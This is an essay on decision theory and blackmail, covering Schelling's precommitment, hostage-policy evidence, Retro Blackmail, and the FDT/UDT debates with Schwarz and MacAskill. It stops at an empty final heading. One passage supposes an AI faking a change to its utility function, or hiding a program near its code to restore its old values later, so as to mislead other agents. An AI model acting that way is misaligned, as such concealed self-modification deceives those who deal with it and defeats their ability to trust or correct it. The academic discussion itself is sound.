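In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that someone with no reason to carry out a threat may still have a reason to bind himself to it in advance. Suppose the blackmailer signs a contract to pay a third party 20 units if he backs down. After a refusal, he would rather lose 5 by carrying out the threat than lose 20 by breaking his word. The agent therefore expects to lose 100 by refusing and hands over 10, so the blackmailer never has to carry out the threat or pay the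 20 units.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) suggested the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to carry out the stated action anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, while one who says he will shoot is making a threat. A trespasser gains nothing from being known to ignore warnings, because the landowner will call the police regardless.

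In practice, a blackmailer can't be sure how the agent will respond. Let y be the probability that it yields. A threat he has bound himself to carry out is then worth 10y − 5(1 − y) to him, which is positive only if y is above 1/3. In Soares and Fallenstein's virus example, the researcher gains 100 million dollars if the agent pays and loses 150 million if it doesn't. A researcher who cared only about the average result would deploy the virus only if y was above 60%. The researcher in the example is risk-averse, so y would have to be higher still. An agent expected to refuse half the time would therefore be safe from this researcher.

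The size of the threatened loss doesn't appear in these formulas, although a larger loss may make the agent more likely to yield. Schelling noted that no threat is too large to deter someone unless its size makes it hard to believe, because a threat that works is never carried out. The threat also doesn't have to hurt the target more than the person making it. In one of Schelling's examples, a driver threatens to smash an old car with a new one. In another, a man knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets 10 dollars, and he is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

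A blackmailer can also make a threat more credible by splitting it into small steps. Cutting off a tenant's utilities may work better than threatening a forcible eviction, because the landlord has already begun to act and the pressure grows with time.

### How giving up options can help

Schelling used the example of a house sale to show the value of binding oneself. The house is worth 20,000 dollars to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than 21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather accept 16,000 than lose the sale, the buyer gets the house for that price because he made some of his own options worse.

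The bet's weakness is that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. Bets with many people would be harder to undo. An artificial agent has a similar weakness if its developers can reverse its commitments, because a blackmailer can pressure the developers instead.

Targets of threats can use the same tactic. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock system, so a robber gains nothing by threatening the driver. Time locks on bank vaults protect bank staff in much the same way. Police officers can write a car's licence number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver, so the driver can't use a threat to stop them from issuing it.

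In the threat game, the agent could agree to forfeit 200 units if it ever yields. It would then lose 210 by yielding, so it would rather refuse and lose 100. A blackmailer who knew this would expect to lose 5 by making a threat he was bound to carry out, and would leave the agent alone. Any forfeit above 90 would be enough. With a smaller one, the agent would still yield, and would lose more by doing so.

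This is a precommitment, and the blackmailer must learn of it before he binds himself. If he learns of the agent's forfeit only after signing his contract, he will carry out the threat and both will lose. Likewise, a truck driver who can't open the lock is in more danger from a robber who hasn't seen the sign. Since each side gains by binding itself first, they may race to do so and make conflicting commitments.

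Schelling thought a target's best protection might be genuine stubbornness or disbelief, because it is more convincing than pretence. He added that both sides lose if the blackmailer fails to notice it and commits himself to the threat anyway.

### When refusing is the better policy

Whether refusing is the better policy depends on how many threats it prevents. In the heron case, the agent loses 10 by yielding and an expected 100 by refusing. If an agent known to yield meets 50 threats, while one known to refuse meets only 1, the first loses 500 in total and the second an expected 100. Refusing is then the better policy, even though yielding loses less each time a threat arrives.

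| Threats met if known to yield | Threats met if known to refuse | Expected loss per refusal | Total loss from yielding | Total loss from refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 500 | 100 | Refuse |
| 5 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | Yield |
| 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | Yield |

In the second row, yielding attracts only 5 threats, so the agent gains too little by deterring 4 of them. In the third row, the penalty is ten times larger and just as likely, and the agent loses more from the one threat that still arrives than it would by yielding to all 50.

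More generally, let m be the number of threats that an agent known to yield can expect, and n the number that an agent known to refuse can expect. Let c be the cost of yielding once and r the expected loss from refusing once. Refusing is the better policy if:

m × c > n × r, or equally, m/n > r/c

With c at 10 and r at 100, refusal is worthwhile only if an agent known to yield attracts more than ten times as many threats as one known to refuse. If r is 1,000, it must attract more than a hundred times as many.

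For a hazard, such as the householder's fire, m and n are equal. The condition then becomes c > r, so the agent should refuse only if it loses more by yielding than by refusing.

If an agent known to refuse threats never receives any, n is zero and refusal is the better policy however large the penalty. In practice, some blackmailers will misjudge the agent or never hear about its policy. Others will want to do the harm anyway, or will send everyone the same demand without considering who is likely to give in. Suppose the agent has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving even one threat, but refusing it would lose the agent 1 million in expectation. Refusal then has an expected loss of 1,000, which is worse than losing 500 by yielding to 50 threats.

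Precommitment therefore removes only the threats that depend on the agent's policy. If the agent's possible losses are unbounded, and the probability it assigns to a threat falls more slowly than the threatened loss grows, then for any n above zero some threat is large enough to make refusal the worse policy. An agent that can precommit still needs a way to handle unbounded losses.

### Evidence from kidnappings

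Governments face this choice when terrorists take hostages. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to precommit to not negotiating. In their model, the government first decides how much to spend on making kidnappings likely to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack. If they attack and take hostages, the government makes concessions or refuses.

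*Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) lists the conditions under which a pledge not to negotiate with terrorists works. The terrorists must believe the pledge, and they must gain only from concessions. The government must know beforehand what it will lose by refusing, and must spend enough to prevent successful kidnappings. Sandler and Arce doubt all of these assumptions. Some groups benefit from publicity or martyrdom even without concessions, so they may attack a government that they fully expect to refuse.

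A government may also regret its pledge if the terrorists capture someone important enough. Sandler and Arce cite the Reagan administration, which traded arms for hostages in 1985 and 1986 despite its stated policy. They conclude that something, such as a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for breaking the pledge, has to take away the government's ability to go back on its word.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) provide evidence on whether refusal reduces kidnappings. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. It estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013, depending on the group.

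These estimates suggest that kidnappers respond to policy, but far less than the blackmailers in the first row of the table. An 87% increase makes m/n equal to 1.87, so refusing is the better policy only if the loss from refusing in each case is less than 1.87 times the loss from yielding.

Refusing may well do more harm than that. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* found that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. If these figures could be combined with the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, a country that made concessions would have 187 citizens kidnapped for every 100 from a country that refused. Yet the country that refused would have more citizens who were not freed, 75 compared with about 37.

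The calculation is rough because jihadist groups might treat Americans worse whatever their government's policy, and it leaves out what terrorists do with ransom money. New America disputes that concessions attract kidnappers, reporting that citizens of countries that make concessions don't appear to be kidnapped at disproportionately high rates. That comparison could miss an effect, because countries that refuse may be more attractive targets for other reasons. The evidence doesn't settle which policy is better, but it shows that a government can't assume refusing will end threats.

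### Why an agent may refuse to bind itself

Soares and Fallenstein argue that designers can't leave decision theory to an intelligent agent and expect it to see that precommitment is useful and rewrite its own code accordingly. Their reason is that an agent with a flawed decision theory will also use that theory to decide which changes to make.

Their argument starts with a case in which a causal decision theory (CDT) agent does improve itself. The agent is about to be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. CDT recommends defecting, since this earns the agent 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy does. Both would therefore defect and get 1. But before it is copied, the agent can see that rewriting itself to cooperate will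 cause its copy to cooperate too, so it makes the change and both get 2.

If the agent waits until after the copying, CDT recommends leaving its code alone. The copy is now a separate machine, so the agent can't change it by modifying itself. The agent's goals are the same as before, but CDT's recommendation is different because the copying is in the past.

A CDT agent would therefore rewrite itself to handle situations that begin after the rewrite, but would still do badly in those that began earlier. Soares and Fallenstein show that this leaves it open to blackmail by anyone who has its original source code. In their Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher with the computer virus obtains this code. The agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. The demand is still 100 million dollars to prevent a loss of 150 million, and the researcher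 still has to be confident that the agent will pay.

The researcher knows that the agent can rewrite itself. The researcher therefore has to predict, from the original code, whether the agent would use its chance to precommit to refusing and, if not, whether it would pay. If the prediction is that the agent would precommit, the researcher leaves it alone.

A CDT agent turns down the chance. It reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on the original code, which the researcher already has, so nothing it does now can affect the prediction.

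| What the researcher predicts | Agent's loss if it precommits to refusing | Agent's loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will refuse | 0 | 0 |
| The agent will pay | 150 million dollars | 100 million dollars |

Precommitting never helps in this table, and it costs the agent 50 million dollars if the researcher predicts payment. The agent therefore leaves its code unchanged. The researcher, who can read this reasoning in the original code, deploys the virus and collects 100 million dollars.

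The agent might even pay to avoid the change. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain that the researcher has predicted payment would give up 49 million dollars to stay free to pay the blackmailer. It would then lose 149 million in total, still less than the 150 million it expects to lose after precommitting. If it put the chance of that prediction at only 50%, it would pay up to 25 million.

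Soares and Fallenstein want an agent to reason from the fact that the researcher is predicting its decision. Whatever reasoning leads the agent to accept or reject the change will also appear in the researcher's prediction. If the agent accepts the change, the researcher will have predicted that and will not deploy the virus. Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are attempts to make this reasoning precise.

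Soares and Fallenstein work through Retro Blackmail only for CDT, but they say that evidential decision theory (EDT) has a similar instability for similar reasons. In their example of the company scandal, an EDT agent would bind itself to refuse before the researcher's message arrives, because agents that refuse lose far less on average. Once the message has arrived, binding itself to refuse would be a sure sign of a scandal, so the agent would not do it and would pay.

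In Retro Blackmail, an EDT agent should accept the change if it gets the chance before learning what the researcher has predicted, because accepting would be good evidence that the researcher had predicted a refusal. If the agent first learned that the researcher had predicted payment, accepting would no longer be evidence of a predicted refusal, and the agent would decline, as a CDT agent does.

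A defender of CDT could reply that the agent in Retro Blackmail makes no mistake. Its original code is out of its control by the time it chooses, so its loss may come from having been built badly. This reply doesn't help the designer, who chooses the original code before anyone can steal it. At that point, even CDT recommends building an agent that refuses. The designer can't safely rely on the agent to change itself into one that refuses, because a blackmailer with the original code can tell whether it would have done so.

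### Changing the agent's own values

A forfeit binds an agent only if someone can enforce it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* proposes that an AI could instead rewrite its utility function to treat giving in to blackmail as a terrible outcome, so that it would want to refuse. The idea builds on a suggestion by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that an agent might give itself a desire for costly revenge to deter attackers.

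The paper sets three conditions for such a change. The AI must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how other agents will treat it, and other agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function. In the threat game, an AI that lost 200 units of utility whenever it yielded would refuse to hand over the 10. It would be better off by its old values because blackmailers would leave it alone.

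Blackmail is hard to define. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* describes two agents that must agree on how to split 100 dollars or both get nothing. An agent whose values made it refuse anything below 80 dollars would probably get its way. This seems close to blackmail, but it is hard to say how it differs from reasonably asking for 50 dollars, or from a barista refusing to hand over a coffee without payment. An AI with too broad a definition couldn't buy coffee, and if the definition were too narrow, a blackmailer could present his demand as an ordinary trade. The AI might also want to be able to bribe some enemies to change sides.

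Stubbornness stops working when both sides adopt it. If two agents that each insist on 80 dollars meet, they both get nothing.

Other agents may also doubt that the change is real. An AI would do better by its old values if it could fool everyone into thinking it had changed, or change now and switch back later. It might hide a program near its code to restore its old utility function later. After the change, it would want to prevent this, so it would have to spend resources searching for anything its earlier self had hidden. Other agents would know about the danger and trust it less. A good record of keeping its word would reassure them less than a person's would, since an AI that had ruined its reputation could rewrite itself again to win back their trust.

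A series of changes can also leave the AI with values far from its original ones. In one of the paper's examples, an AI that wants paperclips allies with one that wants thumbtacks, and each adopts a utility function that values both equally. They then meet a third AI, which likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It credibly threatens war unless they adopt its values, and they agree because the extra thumbtacks will more than make up for the lost paperclips. The first AI ends up hating paperclips, although each change looked like an improvement at the time. It could have prevented this by adding a rule at the first change to accept later ones only if they were also good by its original values.

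The size of the added penalty matters too. An AI that loses 200 units for yielding, plus the 10 it hands over, will still yield to a threat of 1,000 if it expects the blackmailer to carry it out. The paper suggests giving the AI an enormous dislike of yielding, but when losses have no limit, someone can always threaten a larger one. An infinite dislike would bring back the problem with infinite prohibitions, where the slightest risk outweighs everything else.

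*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* also suggests that an AI could use this method to become immune to Pascal's mugging. The paper's first condition is an obstacle here, because the AI has to prefer the change under its old utility function. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips expects to lose 10,000 of them if it stays as it is, because 1,000 muggers will take 10 each. If it becomes an agent that refuses, it expects to meet only one mugger, who threatens to destroy 10²⁰ paperclips. Refusing him raises the probability of that loss by 10⁻¹², which is an expected loss of 100 million paperclips. The AI would therefore choose to remain open to mugging under its old utility function.

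The change would be worthwhile only if it reduced the AI's chance of ever meeting such a mugger below 1 in 10,000. Even that wouldn't be enough if the mugger threatened a thousand times as many paperclips and the AI found him just as believable.

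## Decision procedures that choose policies instead of single acts

An AI that rewrites its values to resist blackmail has to do so before a blackmailer makes her plans, and then convince others that the change will last. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and functional decision theory (FDT) are meant to make such rewriting unnecessary. An agent that follows either theory acts as it would have committed to act, even if it never had a chance to commit.

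### Keeping a commitment that nobody made

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the idea with a case from Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take it to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce payment, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once the agent is in the city, it gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. An agent that follows either theory therefore can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave it in the desert. That agent's expected loss is $990,000. An agent that would pay can make the promise honestly. If the driver wrongly doubts it 1% of the time, its expected loss is about $11,000.

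A CDT or EDT agent that foresaw this situation would choose to precommit to paying. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that precommitting takes foresight and can use up resources. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. Critics reject this inference because paying in the city, unlike committing in the desert, can't change what the driver does.

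### What each theory varies and what it holds fixed

Under all four theories, an agent should maximise expected utility. They differ in what the agent supposes when it imagines choosing differently. Let U be utility, a an act, x what the agent has observed, π a policy, and E the expected value. The vertical bar means "given".

EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | act = a, observation = x]

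CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(act = a), observation = x]

UDT: choose the policy π with the highest E[U | policy = π]

FDT: choose the output a with the highest E[U | do(FDT(x) = a)]

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that the agent imagines setting a variable directly, recalculates whatever depends on it, and leaves everything else unchanged.

An EDT agent holds its observation fixed and updates its other beliefs as if it had learned that it did a. A CDT agent holds fixed its observation and everything its act doesn't cause, including any prediction someone has already made about it.

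A UDT agent compares whole policies using its prior, the probabilities it had before it observed anything, so the observation x does not appear in the formula. The agent then looks up what the best policy prescribes for x.

In the last formula, FDT(x) is the output of the agent's decision procedure when the input is x. An FDT agent varies this output wherever someone runs or predicts the procedure, and holds fixed whatever doesn't depend on it. The agent's observation only determines which output it varies. Yudkowsky and Soares use this version for simplicity. They prefer one that chooses a whole policy, but they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

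In functional decision theory (FDT), the relation between a procedure and its predictors is called subjunctive dependence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both display 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but both depend on the same piece of arithmetic. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence. Buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo, so FDT takes account of the shared arithmetic but not the shared colour.

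In Soares and Fallenstein's scandal example, an EDT agent pays the researcher. An FDT agent refuses because its decision procedure affects whether the researcher sends the message, but not whether there is a scandal.

### Separating updatelessness from dependence

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates two ways in which FDT departs from CDT. In an ordinary causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. A mechanised graph also includes the rule that governs each variable, which for a decision is the agent's policy.

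Applied to a blackmailer who sends a letter only to agents she expects to pay, the main chain of such a graph is:

policy → prediction → letter → payment → loss

Two more arrows run from the policy to the payment and from the letter to the loss.

A CDT agent that has received the letter imagines setting the payment directly. This cuts the causal arrows leading into the payment, so the imagined change can't affect the prediction. An updateless agent doesn't treat the letter as given and imagines setting its policy instead, which affects the loss through both the payment and the prediction.

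The agent has to choose a policy and also stop treating the observation as given. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the first change alone is not enough. If the agent takes the letter as given, the prediction no longer affects the loss, and the agent pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a test case with two transparent boxes. One contains 1,000 dollars. The other contains 1,000,000 dollars only if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected the agent to leave the 1,000 behind on seeing the million. An agent that would take both boxes wins 11,000 dollars on average, while one committed to leaving the 1,000 when it sees the million averages 990,010. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, because it does better when it can't see whether the million is there.

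FDT also differs from CDT in what it counts as an effect. Suppose two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If only physical effects count, changing the policy on one machine doesn't change the policy on the other, so even an updateless CDT agent defects. FDT counts logical effects, so the agent imagines the same source code producing a different policy wherever it runs. The other program's policy then changes too, and the agent cooperates.

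| Theory | Two transparent boxes, both full | Prisoner's Dilemma with an identical program |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both | Defects |
| EDT | Takes both | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | Leaves the 1,000 | Defects |
| Updateless EDT | Leaves the 1,000 | Cooperates |
| FDT | Leaves the 1,000 | Cooperates |

Dai's UDT is hard to place in this table because it has no complete formal definition, and neither does FDT. MacDermott and colleagues think the two theories are meant to use the same notion of dependence.

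Updatelessness is therefore enough to make an agent refuse blackmail when its policy physically affects the prediction. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher predicts from an old copy of the agent's code, so changing the agent's present policy has no physical effect on the prediction. To refuse in that case, the agent also needs FDT's notion of dependence.

An experimenter can learn what an act causes by assigning acts at random to similar agents and comparing the results. Nobody knows a comparable way to discover what depends on the output of a mathematical function, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using updateless EDT instead. It needs only correlations and seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers consider questionably defined.

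### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares test the theories on a threat with the same structure as Soares and Fallenstein's computer virus. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1 million, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay when it receives her letter. We first assume that she predicts perfectly.

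Once the letter has arrived, a CDT agent pays, as it did when the virus was in place, because paying causes a loss of 1,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000. An EDT agent also pays, because given the letter, learning that it had paid would mean a loss of 1,000 dollars, while learning that it had refused would mean a loss of 1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict that both agents will pay, so she targets them.

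An FDT agent first supposes that its procedure outputs "pay" when given the letter. The blackmailer would have predicted this and started the program, so the agent would lose 1,000 dollars. It then supposes that its procedure outputs "refuse". She would have predicted that and not started the program, so the agent would lose nothing.

| Choice | Loss that CDT and EDT agents expect | Loss that an FDT agent compares |
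|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refuse | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The FDT agent refuses, and a blackmailer who understands its reasoning never starts the program. The agent gets the benefit of precommitment without signing a contract or altering its code. It also does not want to switch to CDT if a letter arrives, because it calculates that a procedure that switched would attract blackmail.

An FDT agent holding a letter may consider a world in which the letter never came, which may seem absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a CDT agent does something equally odd when it faces a perfect predictor, because it imagines proving the predictor wrong, which can't happen either. This is a fair reply to the charge that FDT agents believe they can change the past. But if both theories ask an agent to imagine something impossible, we still need a reason to prefer one impossibility to the other.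 Yudkowsky and Soares prefer FDT's because, they argue, FDT agents end up with more utility.

### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

Let e be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. An agent that would pay always gets the letter and loses 1,000 dollars. An agent that would refuse gets it with probability e and then loses 1,000,000. Refusing is the better policy if:

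e × 1,000,000 < 1,000, or equally, e < 0.001

The FDT agent therefore refuses only if the blackmailer's error rate is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example with a rate of 0.09%, where refusing has an expected loss of 900 dollars and the agent refuses. They then write that it would pay if the rate were 0.011%. This must be a slip, because the expected loss would then be only 110 dollars. At 0.11% the expected loss is 1,100 dollars, and the agent does pay.

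The calculation counts only the blackmailer's mistakes about refusers. If she also overlooks some agents that would have paid, a policy of paying loses less on average. If she misses 20% of them, for example, an agent that would pay loses 800 dollars on average, and refusing is better only if e is below 0.08%.

The predictor's errors reintroduce a small probability of a large penalty. The FDT agent multiplies the loss by e, the probability that it will be threatened at all if it is an agent that refuses, instead of by the probability of the penalty once a threat has arrived. If the threatened loss is 1 billion dollars, e has to be below 1 in a million, and if it is 1 quadrillion dollars, e has to be below 1 in a trillion.

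Functional decision theory (FDT) has the same weakness against unbounded losses as any other precommitment, because it still maximises expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that utility is bounded in a way that keeps every expected utility finite.

Even in the ordinary case, the agent may struggle to tell whether the error rate is low enough. If the true rate were 0.1%, there would be about a 5% chance that 3,000 refusers in a row received no letter. An agent relying only on such a record would need roughly 3,000 cases to be confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

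### Refusing after the letter has arrived

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a blackmailer who will ruin someone by revealing an indiscretion unless the victim pays $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and the victim is certain never to be in such a situation again, so refusing can't deter future blackmail. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz objects that this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

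He also disputes that FDT agents do better, since that depends on which agents one compares. For example, one could compare a million agents that would pay in mechanical blackmail with a million that would refuse, with an error rate of 0.09%.

| | Agents that would pay | Agents that would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letters received | 1,000,000 | 900 |
| Loss per letter | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total loss | 1 billion | 900 million |

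The refusers lose less in total, but among agents that have received a letter, each refuser loses a thousand times as much as each payer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the totals. Schwarz would compare how agents do in the same decision problem, however they got into it, and he accepts that he can't prove his test is the right one.

A defender of FDT on LessWrong argued that Schwarz was wrong to assume that the person receiving the threat is real. The blackmailer has to imagine how her victim would respond, so "you" may exist only in her prediction, and refusing makes this very likely. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defender's argument works best against a perfect predictor, because then no real refuser receives a letter. Once the predictor can err, there are 900 real refusers in the table, and an agent that knows it is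 one of them can't use this argument to justify accepting ruin.

Schwarz also objects that an agent following FDT must consider what would follow if FDT in general recommended an act, which may affect more than how the agent is treated. Suppose someone knows that having children would make them miserable, and has reason to believe that their father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended not having children, they would probably not exist, and they would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, which leaves them worse off than someone who follows CDT.

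A commenter objected that the father must have had the same reason for having children, and so must his own father, and so on back through the generations. Eventually this reaches an ancestor who had no such reason and so would have had no children. Schwarz replied that he had described only a significant probability, so the case involves no contradiction. The example has no blackmailer who responds to the agent's policy, so it is harder to defend the bad outcome as necessary for deterrence.

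Schwarz accepts that a disposition to refuse blackmail can be useful. He would give a CDT agent this disposition by changing what it wants, for instance by making it proud enough to prefer ruin to submission. Refusing would then be the best act by the agent's own values, even after the blackmail letter arrived. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* proposes the same kind of change. In both proposals, it is difficult to define blackmail and to choose how strong the new desire should be.

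### The bomb in the box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill describes a case with no blackmailer. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but the agent can see a bomb in it that will burn it to death if it takes that box.

A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box it would take. She put a bomb in the left-hand box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. Her error rate was 1 in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she had predicted the agent would take the right-hand box, and so had planted the bomb. The agent is the last one left in the universe, so nobody else will ever learn of its choice.

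CDT and EDT both recommend paying 100 dollars. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left-hand box, even though it contains the bomb. If the agent's procedure outputs "left", the simulation would almost certainly have output "left" too, and the predictor would have put no bomb in that box. The policy of taking the left-hand box therefore saves 100 dollars in all but one of every 10²⁴ cases.

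The condition from mechanical blackmail also applies here, with a cost of 100 dollars and an error rate of 10⁻²⁴. FDT recommends choosing the bomb if the agent values its life at less than 10²⁶ dollars. An agent that gave its death infinite weight would pay the 100 dollars, but it would then have the problems that come with infinite prohibitions.

MacAskill argues that FDT violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each option will bring should take the one with the highest utility. Because the agent can see the bomb and knows what will happen, MacAskill thinks the predictor's error rate is irrelevant to its choice.

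*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) replies that agents disposed to take the left-hand box almost never find a bomb in it. It quotes a commenter who compares MacAskill's argument to judging air travel by looking only at people whose plane crashed. The comparison is only partly apt, because passengers choose to fly before they know whether the plane will crash, while MacAskill's agent chooses after seeing the bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that critics overlook the subjunctive dependence in such cases. But MacAskill can grant that the simulation and the agent almost always agree, because his example is the rare case where they don't.

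Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, offers a more precise defence. He takes "UDT gets the most utility" to mean that UDT gets the highest expected utility under the prior that defines the problem. The error rate is part of that problem, so he includes the cases in which the agent sees no bomb. He adds that a decision problem should specify clearly how agents are put into it, and that a theory should be judged by how its followers fare under that whole process.

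MacAskill objected that this would make agents ignore what they learn. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and prefers hummus. Avocado looks better by their prior, but they should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that a policy can respond to evidence. "Choose whichever one you turn out to like" has a higher expected utility by the prior than "always choose avocado". UDT therefore responds to evidence in the usual way, except when someone's treatment of the agent depends on how it would respond to that evidence.

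Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left-hand box, the best policy is to take the left-hand box when it is empty and the right-hand box when the left one contains a bomb. The simulation then takes the left-hand box, so the predictor normally plants no bomb, and an agent that does see one can pay 100 dollars and live. In this case, UDT gives the same answer as MacAskill. His objection requires the simulation to have seen a bomb too, so that the predictor normally plants a bomb for agents who would pay to avoid it.

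This makes the case much more like blackmail. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) compares it to ransomware. A criminal encrypts a company's files and demands 100 dollars, but only if she predicts that the company will pay, because attacking a company that refuses would lose her money. A company with a policy of refusing will almost never be attacked, though it will lose its files on the rare occasion when she predicts wrongly. The comparison makes refusal look more reasonable by giving the predictor a motive. MacAskill's predictor is dead and has no motive, but the policy's expected loss is the same in both cases.

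### Acts, policies and the designer's choice

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* sums up the dispute: "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy." Guaranteed Payoffs assumes that we should evaluate an act given everything the agent knows when it acts, while Demski's criterion assumes that we should evaluate a policy given what the agent knew before it observed anything. Each side's principle already contains its conclusion, so the bomb case can't show that either is mistaken, but it does show how much a person has to accept to judge every choice by its policy.

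MacAskill thinks one can evaluate both acts and dispositions. Under his "global" version of CDT, the right act or disposition is the one with the best expected consequences. It may be right to become someone who refuses blackmail and still wrong to refuse when a blackmail letter arrives. He sees no contradiction, because a good disposition can produce a bad act.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the same behavior in terms closer to the critics' own. It treats refusal as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. On this view, the agent can admit that paying would be better for it now and still refuse, because its earlier self would have wanted it to.

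The designer of an artificial agent would naturally evaluate its policy, since even CDT recommends building an agent that refuses blackmail if the error rate is low enough. But the finished agent must also refuse when a blackmail letter arrives. If it judges each act separately by CDT and can rewrite itself, it has a reason to remove its disposition to refuse once it receives a letter. An agent that judges its policy has no such reason, which gives FDT and UDT a practical advantage whether or not refusing is the rational act.

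The advantage holds only in situations that the designer can foresee well enough to assign them probabilities. MacAskill points out that the best procedure to build into an AI depends on what the world contains and on how much the machine can compute. He expects that procedure to be far messier than any of these theories.

### When a prediction counts as the agent's own choice

A designer of an FDT agent also has to specify which predictors depend on its decision procedure. MacAskill imagines a predictor who goes only by nationality, because Scottish people tend to leave the 1,000 dollars behind and English people tend to take it. She may predict quite well without modelling anyone's reasoning. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the intuition in favour of leaving the money never seemed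 to depend on how the predictor worked.

He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. Imagine a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. If the minus sign means "negative" in that country, the calculator is performing a different calculation from ours, but if it means "positive", only the notation differs. An FDT agent's choice could therefore depend on how someone interprets such symbols.

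*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes a version of FDT that avoids the question. Its agent defaults to what CDT recommends. It looks for processes whose inputs and outputs match its own after some consistent relabelling. The two calculators match in this sense, whatever the minus sign means. The agent departs from CDT only if it expects to gain by choosing as though it also controlled the matching process, after allowing for the chance that the two don't match.

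Familiar kinds of evidence can indicate a match. Two machines may run identical code, or an investigator may try many inputs and find none on which they differ. Randomised trials can test someone who claims to predict the agent. Nationality fails these tests because the agent can't change it by choosing differently. Under the proposal, a small change in how a predictor works can reverse the recommendation, because it may create or remove a match that the agent can use.

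This makes FDT easier to apply, but it also gives the small probability another way back in. Suppose the agent has received the letter in mechanical blackmail and gives probability q to the blackmailer's prediction matching its own procedure. If there is a match, refusing means that she would not have sent the letter. If there isn't, the letter is there regardless and refusing loses 1,000,000 dollars. The agent therefore refuses only if:

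(1 − q) × 1,000,000 < 1,000, or equally, q > 0.999

An agent that is 99% sure a blackmailer can predict its choice will pay her. If the threatened loss is $1 billion, it will pay unless it is more than 99.9999% sure. The blackmailer can therefore get her money either by threatening something worse or by giving the agent a slight reason to doubt that she can predict its choice.

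## Threats from agents that are simulated or do not yet exist

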